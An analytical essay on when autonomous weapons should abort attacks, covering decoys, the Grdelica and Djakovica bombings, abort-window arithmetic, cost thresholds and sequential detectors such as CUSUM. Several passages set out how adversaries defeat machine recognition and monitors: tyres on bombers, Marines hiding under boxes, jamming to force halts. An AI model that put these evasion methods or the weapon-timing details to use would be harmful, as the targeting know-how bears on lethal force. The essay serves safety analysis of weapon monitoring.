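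The officers describe these decoys as "medium fidelity". Reconnaissance drones often send back low-resolution video from high up, so a copy made of painted wood and broken parts can be good enough. Soldiers stay nearby to move the fake equipment and tend it after a strike, which makes it look more like a working battery. A monitor that treated nearby activity as proof of a real target would therefore make the decoy more effective.

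Russia has used disguise and false targets at Engels-2, a bomber base about 300 miles from Ukraine. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of its bombers, and Russia has also painted bomber silhouettes on the tarmac. Some observers thought the tyres were armour against drones. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, cited them as an example of a change that makes aircraft hard for many computer vision models to recognise, according to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024). This supports the explanation that Russia was trying to confuse missile seekers, but Moore gave no figures for how many missiles the tyres had diverted.

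### Eight Marines and a cardboard box

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre describes a test of a system for detecting people, built under a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Eight US Marines spent six days helping to train the system (Futurism, *Marines evaded military robot hiding inside cardboard box*). They then put it in the middle of a traffic circle and tried to reach it undetected.

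All eight Marines fooled the DARPA robot. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a tree, according to Inquirer Technology's *DARPA Robot Fooled By Marines Hiding In Boxes*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* says that they worked out how to beat it in only a day.

The eight attempts are a small sample and were not independent, since Marines who shared a box would normally succeed or fail together. DARPA also told Business Insider that detection in its next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The earlier test is still a clear case of opponent-chosen shift, because the Marines had just spent six days learning what the system recognised.

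An out-of-distribution (OOD) score computed for each detected object would not have helped, because the system detected nobody. A score for the whole image might have flagged a moving box. The same weakness could endanger civilians, who also carry large boxes and shelter under tarpaulins.

### How quickly countermeasures arrive

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in March 2024 that the Excalibur shell hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6 per cent after six weeks of Russian adaptation. If the hit rate fell by the same proportion each day, it halved about every 12 days. Patt also said that a new weapon stays at peak efficiency for only about two weeks, as quoted in Isegoria's *The peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024).

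This may overstate the speed. Excalibur's decline took months, according to the Ukrainian assessments that The Washington Post obtained. JDAM bombs declined faster in the same assessments, with their hit rate falling within weeks of their first use in February 2023, according to Kyiv Post.

Drones change at a similar pace. Samuel Bendett, a drone expert at the research organisation CNA, estimated that Russia and Ukraine developed new drones and defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months. David Kirichenko, a war correspondent, told the think tank CEPA that the cycle typically took a few months but could take a few weeks. Russia modifies its Geran attack drone over weeks, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*.

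Much of this evidence concerns jamming and drone design rather than target recognition. Changing how a target looks could be faster or slower than changing either of those, since a crew can lay tyres on an aircraft's wing in an afternoon but repainting a fleet takes longer.

There is little public evidence about how long retesting takes. Moore gave a hypothetical example in which a military needs six months to retrain a model to recognise aircraft despite the tyres on their wings, and the enemy puts something else on the wings the next day. Testing alone would take about 30 days at ten live flights a day, because 299 failure-free runs are needed to support a failure rate below 1 per cent.

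Suppose each enemy change makes the old tests invalid, and engineers begin work on an update the same day. This is the share of time for which the weapon in use has valid tests behind it:

| Time between enemy changes | 3-day update | 30-day update | 180-day update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| 42 days | 93% | 29% | 0% |
| 90 days | 97% | 67% | 0% |

An update in three days would probably have to rely on simulation, which helps only if the engineers can model the new countermeasure accurately. The table is also pessimistic, since many enemy changes will not affect a given weapon. But when changes do affect the weapon and the enemy makes them faster than engineers can update it, each update is out of date before it arrives.

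### An expiry date for test results

A validated envelope can become outdated even if the weapon does not change, because the tests are evidence only of how the munition performs against launchers as they looked at the time. Once the enemy alters its launchers, the weapon may be outside its envelope even if the weather, terrain and target type match the operational design domain.

One remedy is to give the test results an expiry date. If a munition's approval lapses after four weeks unless someone renews it, a clock can trigger a halt even if the weapon can't detect the new disguise. But the army may run out of approved munitions during a long battle, and an enemy that adapts in the first week still has three weeks to use the disguise before the approval lapses. The approval period also needs to match how quickly the enemy adapts, which may be slowly in peacetime and very quickly after the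 weapon is first used.

Fleet-wide records can provide an earlier signal. A single halt may mean only that a munition met an unusual vehicle, such as a tractor. But if a fleet normally halts in 5 per cent of its engagements, it would be expected to halt in ten out of 200. If the engagements were independent, 20 or more halts would occur by chance in about 0.3 per cent of weeks with 200 engagements. The army couldn't tell from the records whether the cause was snow or new camouflage, but it would have reason to suspend the approval while it investigated.

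A successful decoy doesn't increase the number of halts. It may even reduce them, because decoys made for a particular classifier can be easier to recognise than muddy launchers. To detect decoys, the army has to check what the munitions hit. If 30 per cent of strikes hit decoys and analysts inspect ten strikes at random, the chance that they find none is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3 per cent

provided that they can tell a destroyed decoy from a destroyed launcher.

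Comparing the number of reported kills with the number of real targets can also help reveal errors. Ukraine had received seven Patriot systems, so a report that Russia had destroyed ten should have raised suspicion. This check needs no pictures, but it does need a good estimate of how many real targets exist.

All these records are incomplete in ways the enemy can influence. A munition whose link is jammed sends nothing back, so the strikes analysts can study may come from places with little jamming. Wrecks may disappear, as in Kosovo, or soldiers may tend a destroyed decoy as if it were real. An army could reduce the bias from jamming by sending reconnaissance drones to a random sample of strike sites, including those from which no data arrived.

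### If jamming causes halts, the enemy will jam

The sanctuary objection is that if a weapon halts when its sensing degrades, the enemy can jam constantly around its launchers to create an area the weapon won't attack.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, argues in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point, that enemies already attack sensors, navigation and communications. He says that letting the weapon fire anyway does not defeat the jamming and only treats uncertainty as permission to fire.

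Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. He proposes a "degraded-mode floor", a set of useful actions that the weapon may still take when its evidence is poor. It might lose permission to attack but continue to navigate, track a target, relay data or move to another area. It could also keep permission to attack some types of target if several independent onboard sensors agree, while other types would need fresh confirmation from outside.

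He reports no real case of an enemy forcing halts in this way, so readers have to judge his reply by how it would work on particular weapons.

Pausing an attack during jamming works fairly well for a loitering munition hunting launchers. The munition can circle and keep its track while the enemy jams, and the jammer may have to transmit for up to nine hours, during which other forces can locate and attack it. The jamming delays the strike, but the munition has not hit the wrong vehicle. Other weapons may not need the jammed signal. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable have become an important response to jamming in Ukraine, according to *Speed and Risk* (2026), although a cable that keeps a human operator in control makes the drone less autonomous.

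In Kosovo, cloud protected Yugoslav forces much as jamming might. NATO aborted 3,766 planned sorties because of the weather. Satellite-guided bombs could still hit fixed targets through cloud because they needed only coordinates. This supports Oktenli's idea of keeping permission where other evidence is good enough. Vehicles that moved were harder to attack. The threat of NATO attack kept much of the Yugoslav army's heavy equipment in hiding, which limited its use in battle, but Yugoslav forces still expelled Kosovo Albanians on a large scale. The importance of a sanctuary therefore depends on what the enemy can do from inside it.

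Short bursts of interference are a harder problem for the munition. Oktenli notes that they can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate. He also wants the weapon to withdraw permission as soon as a mandatory check fails, which makes the tactic even easier. If one bad reading stops a dive, an enemy who detects the dive needs to interfere for only a moment of the 16-second abort window. The munition can climb and try again, but each attempt uses fuel. His rule that permission should return slowly prevents the enemy from restarting the attack with one clean reading, but it also prolongs the effect of each burst. Designers can reduce this weakness by giving the munition enough independent sensors that losing one for a second doesn't fail a mandatory check.

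The reply is much weaker for a defensive weapon. Suppose a battery detects a ballistic missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at 1,000 metres per second. The battery has 30 seconds to respond. If a trigger halts the engagement, the battery can still navigate, relay data and keep tracking, but none of these will stop the missile. An enemy could jam the battery just before firing in order to trigger the halt.

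Oktenli accepts that a short-range defensive system facing many missiles at once needs different rules from a munition flying near civilians. The minimum he sets for such a system would have to include firing. For example, the battery could still be allowed to engage tracks that two different types of sensor show moving at missile speed. Suppose it normally intercepts eight of every ten missiles. If jamming halts it completely, all ten get through. If half the missiles still meet the narrower test, it intercepts four.

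That would save lives, though six missiles would get through instead of two. The narrower test should exclude a friendly jet unless the sensors share an error, as the two Patriot batteries near Karbala did.

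## Changes at the target after release

A target can stop being a proper target even when no enemy is using jamming or decoys to fool the weapon. Suppose a munition finds a real launcher, classifies it correctly and begins its dive within its authorised limits. During the dive, a bus may pull up alongside, the crew may climb out and surrender, or the launcher may drive into a village. The munition's self-test and classifier will report no problem because both are working correctly. Only observing the scene again can reveal the change, and this must happen early enough for the munition to turn away.

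### The train on the Grdelica bridge

On 12 April 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft attacked a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. NATO said the bridge was on a supply route for Serb forces in Kosovo. At about 11:40 a bomb hit a five-carriage passenger train crossing the bridge, and a second bomb also hit the train. A committee that reviewed the campaign for the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) estimated that at least ten people were killed and 15 injured. Other estimates are higher.

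The committee called the weapons laser-guided bombs. Amnesty International's *“Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a New York Times report that they were AGM-130s, rocket-boosted bombs with a camera in the nose. The newspaper's report better fits the description by NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, of a "remotely directed attack" from many miles away.

According to Clark, the operator was staring at the aim point on a screen about five inches across. Less than a second before impact, he saw a flash of movement, which was the train, and by then he could not "dump the bomb". Clark showed reporters the video the next day, and the train seemed to appear suddenly.

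But the video was running at nearly three times normal speed, as CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* later reported. The Pentagon said converting the footage had sped it up. NATO discovered the error in October and left the fast version on its website. If Clark took "less than a second" from the tape, the real figure could have been up to three seconds. But he had also spoken to the team at the air base, so the figure may have come from them.

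Ekkehard Wenz, a German critic of NATO's account, analysed the footage and argued that the operator had considerably longer. The committee replied that even on Wenz's estimate the operator probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds, in a fast aircraft whose crew also had to fly and watch for threats. Wenz believed the operator had deliberately aimed at the train. The committee thought this unlikely because the cross hairs stayed on the bridge and the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight.

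The dispute is about how much time the crew had to divert the weapon once the train was visible. A Pentagon spokesman said the faster tape did not change the fact that they could not divert it before then. That is true, but nobody could have expected them to.

### The second bomb

The operator knew about the train before he released the second bomb. According to Clark, he saw that he had not destroyed the bridge, believed he still had to finish the mission, and aimed at the opposite end of the bridge from where the train had come. As the bomb approached, smoke and cloud covered the bridge, and the train had slid forward into the bomb's path.

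The Australian Civil-Military Centre's *Grdelica train bombing* (2024), a set of training slides, puts the second strike "momentarily after" the first. Clark said the pilot "circled back around", which suggests a longer gap and more time to think. The choice of aim point offered little protection, because any point on the bridge was close to the train. Wenz put the bridge at 50 metres long, about the length of two ordinary railway coaches.

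The committee found too little basis to investigate the first bomb. Its members disagreed about whether releasing the second showed recklessness, but agreed that the incident did not meet the committee's criteria for an investigation. In response, Amnesty International (2000) pointed out that the committee had not interviewed the people who directed or carried out the bombing, and that NATO had answered its questions about specific incidents only in general terms. The committee was also deciding whether to open a criminal case, so its conclusion does not mean that the second release was sound.

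One of Amnesty International's two main criticisms was that an aircraft could have flown over beforehand to check for trains. This would have been harder than it sounds. If the bomb flew for a minute and the train was travelling at 25 metres per second, the train was 1.5 kilometres up the line at launch, and a check of the bridge alone would have shown no train.

The other criticism was that the crew should have cancelled the second attack, because the treaty requires attackers to call off strikes that would cause excessive civilian harm. NATO had not argued that destroying the bridge at that moment was worth the likely deaths. This criticism is much stronger, because the bomb was still on the aircraft and the crew did not have to react quickly to hold it back.

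An autonomous weapon could easily repeat the mistake. A natural rule is to attack again if the bridge is still standing, and a program that checked nothing else would release the second bomb. A better trigger would block the next release whenever something unexpected has appeared at the aim point, until a clear view shows that it has gone, so smoke over the bridge would prolong the halt.

Two days after Grdelica, NATO aircraft attacked vehicles near Djakovica in Kosovo and killed some 70 to 75 people, many of them refugees. According to the committee's timeline, someone questioned whether the convoy was military at about 12:40, and the order to suspend attacks came about 20 minutes later, at around 13:00. One aircraft was still dropping bombs at some point between 12:35 and 12:45. NATO later told crews not to attack military vehicles that were mixed in with civilian ones. That rule is simple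 enough for a monitor to apply if it can tell civilian vehicles, such as tractors, from military ones.

### How weapons break off now

A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircrew or a soldier shines on the target. To abort, they move the spot to empty ground, and the bomb follows as far as its fins and the remaining time allow. Switching the laser off is a worse option because the bomb keeps falling towards a place nobody has chosen. Air forces have known this technique for decades, but they do not routinely publish how often it works.

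The AGM-130 sends its camera picture to the cockpit over a two-way data link, and the weapons officer can lock the bomb onto a point, adjust that point, or steer it by hand until impact, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AGM-130 Missile*. Clark said that the first bomb at Grdelica was "locked". If it was an AGM-130, the lock alone should not have stopped the officer from moving the aim point, so the officer probably had too little time. The Air Force describes the link as a means of hitting the target and gives no figure for how late a diversion can begin.

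Some loitering munitions can abandon a dive and try again. AeroVironment's product page for an American anti-armour munition, *Switchblade® 600*, advertises a "wave-off" that lets operators abort "at any time" and then attack the same target or another. The launch announcement, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems* (ASDNews, 2020), cites non-combatants appearing near the target as a reason to use it. Defense Advancement's *AeroVironment Unveils New Loitering Missile System* repeats a narrower claim, that operators can cancel "within seconds of impact".

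These are advertising claims, not test results, and "at any time" cannot be strictly true. At its top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, or about 51 metres per second, the munition is 5 metres from the target a tenth of a second before impact. "Within seconds" could mean two or ten. The wave-off relies on an operator, so it is a way to carry out a halt but does not trigger one.

Cruise missiles can abort an attack without an operator. Trade publications describe Storm Shadow as flying to a preset crash point if it cannot match the target with its stored image and the risk to civilians is high. This is a true halt trigger, but there is little public evidence of it working in combat. In March 2021, after British jets had attacked caves in northern Iraq, photographs appeared of wreckage south of Mosul. Janes identified it as a Storm Shadow, or the French version, that had apparently failed to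 reach its target. The wreckage could have come from a deliberate diversion or an engine failure.

The stored picture also serves only to identify the target. If a train moves onto a bridge after release, the missile may well find a good match, because it is still the right bridge.

### The last useful warning

The abort window closes when the time to impact is shorter than the time needed to halt. For a weapon with an operator, that time has three parts. Suppose the picture and the command take 1 second in total to cross the link, the operator takes 3 seconds to decide, and the weapon takes 3.5 seconds to swing clear. At 250 metres per second, the last useful warning comes at

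250 × (1 + 3 + 3.5) = 1,875 metres

from the target. The speed is realistic for a cruise missile. Airforce Technology gives the German Taurus a cruising speed of about Mach 0.6 to 0.95, which is roughly 200 to 320 metres per second at low altitude.

The operator therefore has to spot the change from almost 1,900 metres away. If each pixel of the seeker covers an angle of 0.25 milliradians, or 0.00025 radians, it covers

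1,875 × 0.00025 ≈ 0.47 metres

of the scene at that range. A person is about half a metre wide, and so roughly one pixel.

An onboard monitor needs no link and can decide faster than an operator. The table compares three cases: an onboard monitor with half a second to decide, an operator, and an operator of a munition as slow as the Switchblade 600. All three use the same seeker and take 3.5 seconds to swing clear.

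| | Fast missile, operator | Fast missile, onboard monitor | Slow munition, operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 250 m/s | 250 m/s | 51 m/s |
| Time needed to halt | 7.5 s | 4 s | 7.5 s |
| Last useful warning | 1,875 m | 1,000 m | about 385 m |
| Width of one pixel | 0.47 m | 0.25 m | 0.10 m |
| Width of a person | 1 pixel | 2 pixels | 5 pixels |

Slowing the weapon down helps more than removing the operator, but a slower weapon is easier to shoot down and gives the target more time to leave.

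Under these assumptions, the operator at Grdelica could not have diverted the bomb in time if he had three seconds left, and it would have been borderline with seven or eight. Three seconds is also little time to notice a train on a small screen, understand what it means and choose where else to send the bomb.

The 3.5 seconds for swinging clear may be too few. A weapon that accelerates sideways at 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration of gravity, moves

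½ × 20 × 3.5² ≈ 120 metres

in that time. This might protect a bus from a small warhead. One version of the AGM-130 carries a blast and fragmentation warhead of the 2,000-pound class, and moving that 120 metres would still leave people near the original target in danger. To move it 500 metres would take about 7.1 seconds, which puts the last useful warning for an operator at nearly 2,800 metres. A pixel there covers 0.7 metres, so a person is smaller than a pixel.

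### What an onboard monitor could detect

A common rule of thumb comes from John Johnson, who tested how well people could make out targets through US Army night-vision equipment in the 1950s. Converted to pixels, his results mean that an observer has about an even chance of detecting an object two pixels across, and of recognising what kind of object it is when it is eight pixels across. Johnson tested people, so the figures are only a rough guide for trained detectors.

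A person half a metre wide spans eight pixels at a range of 250 metres, which a fast missile reaches one second before impact. The onboard monitor needs four seconds, so it would be too late. A vehicle 2.5 metres wide spans eight pixels at 1,250 metres, which would leave the monitor five seconds, just enough time. On the slow munition, the same monitor could recognise the person almost five seconds before impact and turn the munition away in four.

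An infrared seeker may detect a person earlier as a single warm spot. It could not tell the spot from a sheep or a campfire, so halting for every warm spot would cause many false halts. Movement would help to tell them apart, but the weapon's own approach makes everything in the picture move. During the second after the missile passes 1,875 metres, a fixed object 50 metres to one side of the aim point shifts outwards by about 16 pixels. A person walking across the scene adds about three pixels. To detect the walking, the monitor has to subtract the shift caused by the approach accurately.

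The public evidence on detecting people is not encouraging. The camera and lidar detectors that Cao and colleagues compared often missed the same pedestrians, even though the sensors were on cars in city streets, at distances much shorter than 1,000 metres. Tests from a diving seeker are harder to find, though weapon makers may have done some. A claim that a munition can spot civilians during its dive means little without a detection rate, a range and a pixel count.

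Vehicles are more promising because of their size, as long as they are in the picture. Suppose the picture is 640 pixels wide and centred on the aim point. It then extends 320 × 0.25 = 80 milliradians to each side. With *t* seconds to impact, the missile is 250*t* metres away, and the edge of the picture is

250*t* × 0.08 = 20*t* metres

from the aim point. A lorry crossing the view at 25 metres per second, and due to arrive at the moment of impact, is 25*t* metres away. It stays outside the picture until the very end. A faster computer cannot solve this. The weapon needs a wider view, which means more pixels or coarser ones, or a second camera on a drone that watches the road.

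The third check is a lost match with the briefed image, the picture of the target that planners loaded before launch. It can detect that the target has gone, because an empty patch of ground looks very different from a launcher, but it is poor at detecting new arrivals. If the missile compares 10,000 pixels at 1,875 metres, a railway coach changes about 3 per cent of them and a person changes one or two pixels, while a cloud's shadow may change thousands. A threshold strict enough to catch the person would halt the missile on most partly cloudy days.

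Surrender is the hardest change to see, because someone has to recognise raised arms or a white cloth, and a cloth a metre wide is two pixels across at 1,875 metres. A target can also move somewhere it should not be struck. If a launcher drives into a village and the seeker still matches it and stays locked on, the munition follows it there. The monitor can catch this by checking throughout the dive that the predicted impact point is within the area limit.

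### When diverting does more harm

A diverted weapon still lands somewhere. Even if its warhead does not explode, a 1,000-kilogram bomb moving at 250 metres per second has a kinetic energy of 31 million joules, about the energy released by 7 kilograms of TNT. It could wreck a house and may remain unexploded in the ruins. A 15-kilogram Switchblade 600 moving at 51 metres per second has less than a thousandth of that energy.

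Planners can reduce the danger by choosing a crash point in advance, as artillery crews do for Excalibur. But people may have moved into that area since then, and the seeker has been pointed at the target rather than the crash point.

Suppose a monitor reports a possible person beside a launcher, and such reports are right one time in five. If the blast would kill anyone there, continuing the attack would kill 0.2 people on average. Diverting to a field that planners have checked, where there is a 2 per cent chance of one person being present, would kill 0.02. Swerving at the last moment towards the edge of a village, where that chance is 50 per cent, would kill 0.5. The warning therefore justifies a diversion early in the dive, while the weapon can still reach the field, but may not justify one three seconds later.

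This argues against a rule that always diverts, but it is a weak excuse for continuing when the designers never provided anywhere safe to go. The bridge at Grdelica crossed a river, though a large bomb landing in the water could still have hurt people on the train. A monitor could keep a list of checked crash points and continuously work out which ones the weapon can still reach. If none is within reach, the weapon should not begin its dive. During the dive, the abort window closes when the last of those points drops out of reach, which may be well before the weapon becomes physically unable to turn.

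## Choosing between false halts and missed anomalies

Comparing the expected deaths from continuing a dive with those from diverting it determines which to choose in a single case. It also gives a general rule for how likely an anomaly must be before a weapon should halt.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that a relevant anomaly is present. Let C(missed anomaly) be the extra harm from continuing when there is one, and C(false halt) the extra harm from halting when there isn't. Halting is the better choice when

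p × C(missed anomaly) > (1 − p) × C(false halt)

which rearranges to

p > C(false halt) / [C(false halt) + C(missed anomaly)].

If a missed anomaly does 50 times as much harm as a false halt, the weapon should halt whenever the probability of an anomaly exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. It should therefore halt even when it is 97 per cent likely that nothing is wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same point about banks, which can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

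Elkan also warns against measuring losses from different starting points. Suppose destroying a launcher is worth 10 units and hitting a bus does 500 units of harm, which gives the ratio of 50. The munition's price cancels out because the munition is destroyed whether it strikes or ditches after a false halt. If the munition is worth 10 units and a planner wrongly adds that to the loss from a false halt, the threshold rises to 20/520, or 3.8 per cent, and the weapon can continue at nearly twice the risk.

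A planner can also err in the other direction, by treating every missed anomaly as a strike on a bus. Suppose only one in ten leads to a bad strike, and in the other nine the munition hits the launcher anyway. The average cost of a missed anomaly is then

0.1 × 500 − 0.9 × 10 = 41

and the threshold is 10/51, or about 20 per cent. The right sensitivity therefore depends heavily on how often an anomaly leads to harm, which few tests measure.

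The rule also needs a real probability, and a monitor's raw score may not be one. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a study of computer-security alerts, applies the same formula to calibrated scores and escalates very uncertain alerts that fall just short of the threshold. A weapon would need a similar safety margin because calibration tends to fail in new conditions, which is when the monitor matters most.

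### When most halts are false

Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 engagements involve an anomaly. The monitor detects 95 per cent of anomalies and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal engagements.

| | Anomaly present | No anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapon halts** | 9.5 | 49.5 |
| **Weapon continues** | 0.5 | 940.5 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 halts, about one in six, are justified, but the monitor is still worth having if a missed anomaly is 50 times as bad as a false halt. Counting each false halt as 1 unit of harm, the monitor's 49.5 false halts and 0.5 missed anomalies total 49.5 + 0.5 × 50 = 74.5 units. Without a monitor, all 10 anomalies would be missed, for a total of 10 × 50 = 500 units.

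The conclusion changes if anomalies are rarer. If they occur in one engagement in 1,000, the monitor catches an average of 0.95 anomalies and causes about 50 false halts per 1,000 engagements. Each alarm then has a 1.9 per cent chance of being correct, just below the 2 per cent threshold, so the army would do slightly better without the monitor.

Test results can hide this, because testers usually include far more anomalies than a weapon will meet. Elkan shows how to correct a probability for a new base rate. Suppose half the test cases were anomalies and the monitor gives an input a probability of 80 per cent, which is odds of 4 to 1. If only 1 per cent of real engagements involve an anomaly, the odds become

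4 × (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 0.04

or a probability of about 4 per cent. The correction assumes that the anomalies themselves look the same as in the tests, and an enemy can break that assumption.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured how much time simulated robot arms lost to false alarms. When a monitor predicted that an attempt would fail, the robot stopped and started again. Even with an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately, needless restarts wasted more time than the detector saved once false alarms occurred in more than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent of successful attempts. The real monitors passed standard measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons, but acting on their alarms never took less time than leaving the robot alone.

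A failed attempt only delayed the robot, so these percentages don't apply to a weapon that might hit a bus. But a monitor can score well on detection and still make outcomes worse, and its designers can find this out only by assigning a value to the harm from each error.

### Thousands of checks in one minute

A false-alarm rate can apply to one picture or to a whole engagement, and the difference is enormous. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which concerns language models, defines the false-alarm risk as the chance of an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. A weapon needs the same definition. If its monitor wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of frames and checks 30 frames a second for one minute, the chance of at least one false halt is

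1 − 0.999¹⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 83.5 per cent

if the frames are independent. To keep the chance to 5 per cent, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one frame in 35,000.

Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so they are not independent. Suppose the system still falsely flags 0.1 per cent of frames, but each false flag has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame, perhaps because an odd shadow stays in view. The flags then come in runs that average ten frames, and the chance of at least one run in a minute is about 16 per cent.

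A persistence rule halts the weapon only after several flags. If frames were independent, requiring three flags in a row would nearly eliminate false halts. With the shadow, that requirement cuts the chance of a false halt only from 16 per cent to 14 per cent. Requiring 30 in a row cuts it to under 1 per cent, because few runs of flags last that long.

Requiring 30 flags in a row delays the halt. The delay is one second if the monitor flags every frame. If it flags 95 per cent of the frames that show a real anomaly, independently of one another, it will take an average of 2.4 seconds to produce 30 flags in a row. If it flags 80 per cent, the average rises to more than two minutes, far longer than a 20-second dive. A rule of 20 flags in the last 30 frames would catch the same anomaly in about a second, but it would cause more false halts.

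Such a delay played a part in a death in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber was worried about false alarms, so its software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at once would probably not have avoided the collision, but it would have slowed the car.

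### Adding up weak evidence

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, lets evidence build up without demanding an unbroken run. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, give the standard form:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln[g(xₜ) / f(xₜ)])

Here xₜ is the monitor's score at check t, f gives the probability of that score in normal conditions, and g gives its probability during an anomaly. Scores that are more likely during an anomaly than in normal conditions raise the total, and the others lower it. The total cannot fall below zero, so a long uneventful search does not delay a later alarm. The weapon halts when the total reaches a threshold.

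Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in normal conditions and on 1 during an anomaly. Each check then adds the score minus 0.5. Scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9, −0.3 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3, 0.5 and 1.6. A standard approximation gives the effect of the threshold:

| Threshold | Average checks before a false halt | Average checks to detect an anomaly |
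|---|---|---|
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20 |

At ten checks a second, the higher threshold adds one second of delay and extends the average time before a false halt from 90 seconds to almost four hours. That is a very good trade for a munition with a 16-second abort window, although a nine-hour search would still average about two false halts.

For a fair comparison, CUSUM and the other method should produce false alarms equally often. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), another study of language models, adjusts its detectors this way before measuring their delays. A monitor that judged each score separately, with one false alarm in 141,000 checks, would take about 2,400 checks, or four minutes, to detect the same small change that CUSUM detects in two seconds. A single check is enough to detect a sudden large change, such as a camera going black.

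In a test on recorded network traffic, *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams* (2026) used a version of CUSUM to detect cyberattacks. Each of 1,000 simulated episodes had 50 steps of normal traffic followed by 150 steps of an attack. The detector raised an alarm before the attack began in 1.2 per cent of episodes, missed no attacks and took 18.52 steps on average to detect one. That delay would use up less than two seconds of the abort window at ten checks a second, but the whole window at one check a second.

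CUSUM works this well only if normal conditions stay the same. Guo and Su studied software that predicts the movements of other road users and found that its errors switch between a low and a high level as traffic changes. Between 6 and 42 per cent of errors belonged to the high level, depending on the software and the data. A detector tuned to quiet farmland might therefore flag every village as an anomaly. Guo and Su's method estimates the current error level and adjusts the threshold to match, which reduced both detection delays and false alarms in their tests. In a weapon, this is risky because a real anomaly may look like an ordinary difficult scene and get the more lenient threshold.

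### Any trigger, or all of them?

Suppose a munition has two monitors for unfamiliar vehicles. Each detects 95 per cent of them and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal engagements, and their errors are independent. The designers can make the munition halt when any monitor raises an alarm, or only when all of them do. In the earlier 1,000 engagements, with ten anomalies, the results are:

| Rule | Missed anomalies | False halts | Total cost, ratio 50 | Total cost, ratio 200 |
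|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 0.5 | 49.5 | 74.5 | 149.5 |
| Halt if any raises an alarm | 0.025 | 96.5 | 97.8 | 101.5 |
| Halt only if all do | 0.975 | 2.5 | 51.2 | 197.5 |

The "any" rule nearly doubles the false halts, while the "all" rule nearly doubles the missed anomalies. The "any" rule is better than the "all" rule if a missed anomaly is more than 99 times as bad as a false halt, and worse if it is less than 99 times as bad.

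Requiring all triggers to fire before a halt makes sense only for monitors that look for the same anomaly. If one trigger is an expired time limit and the other is an unfamiliar vehicle, requiring both would let the weapon attack after its time ran out as long as the vehicle looked normal. Triggers for different anomalies must each be able to halt the engagement alone, so their false halts add up. Ten triggers that each independently cause a false halt in 0.5 per cent of engagements will together cause one in about 4.9 per cent. Designers therefore need to set a limit on false halts for the whole weapon and divide it among the triggers.

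"Attack only if all checks pass" is the same rule as "halt if any check fails". *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tested a rule of this kind for predicting whether a simulated robot can stop without falling over. Requiring two favourable signals over five steps, instead of one signal at one step, cut the share of unsafe stops wrongly approved from 18 per cent to 9 per cent. The stricter rule still approved 94.3 per cent of safe stops. The comparison changed the number of signals and steps together, so it does not separate their effects.

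### A rocket lost to a ground fault

Rocket Lab launched its Electron rocket for the first time on 25 May 2017, from New Zealand. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, safety officials ended it because their tracking equipment had lost contact with the rocket. The termination system shuts down the engines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017).

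The rocket had not malfunctioned. Rocket Lab said in a statement published by SpaceNews that a contractor had failed to switch on forward error correction, which adds extra data to a signal so that a receiver can correct errors. Without it, the position data arrived badly corrupted, but Rocket Lab's own receivers had not lost the data and showed the rocket on course. The fault disappeared when engineers replayed the recorded radio signal through correctly configured equipment.

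The company had an interest in clearing its rocket, but the US Army agrees with it. The Army's flight safety team from White Sands Missile Range made the decision, and *White Sands Flight Safety Officials Play Role in Space Milestone* (Roberts, 2018) confirms that the rocket was following "a safe and nominal trajectory".

This was a false halt, but the officials applied their rule correctly. A rocket that nobody can track may be heading anywhere, and letting it continue could have killed many people. The monitoring equipment was at fault, and it can fail like any other part of a weapon.

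A rule that ended the flight only if both sets of receivers lost track of the rocket would have saved it. One argument against that rule is that a launch company has an obvious motive to trust its own data. A simpler remedy was to test the contractor's equipment with a recorded signal before launch. An army could similarly feed normal data to a working munition and check that it does not halt.

### Restoring permission slowly

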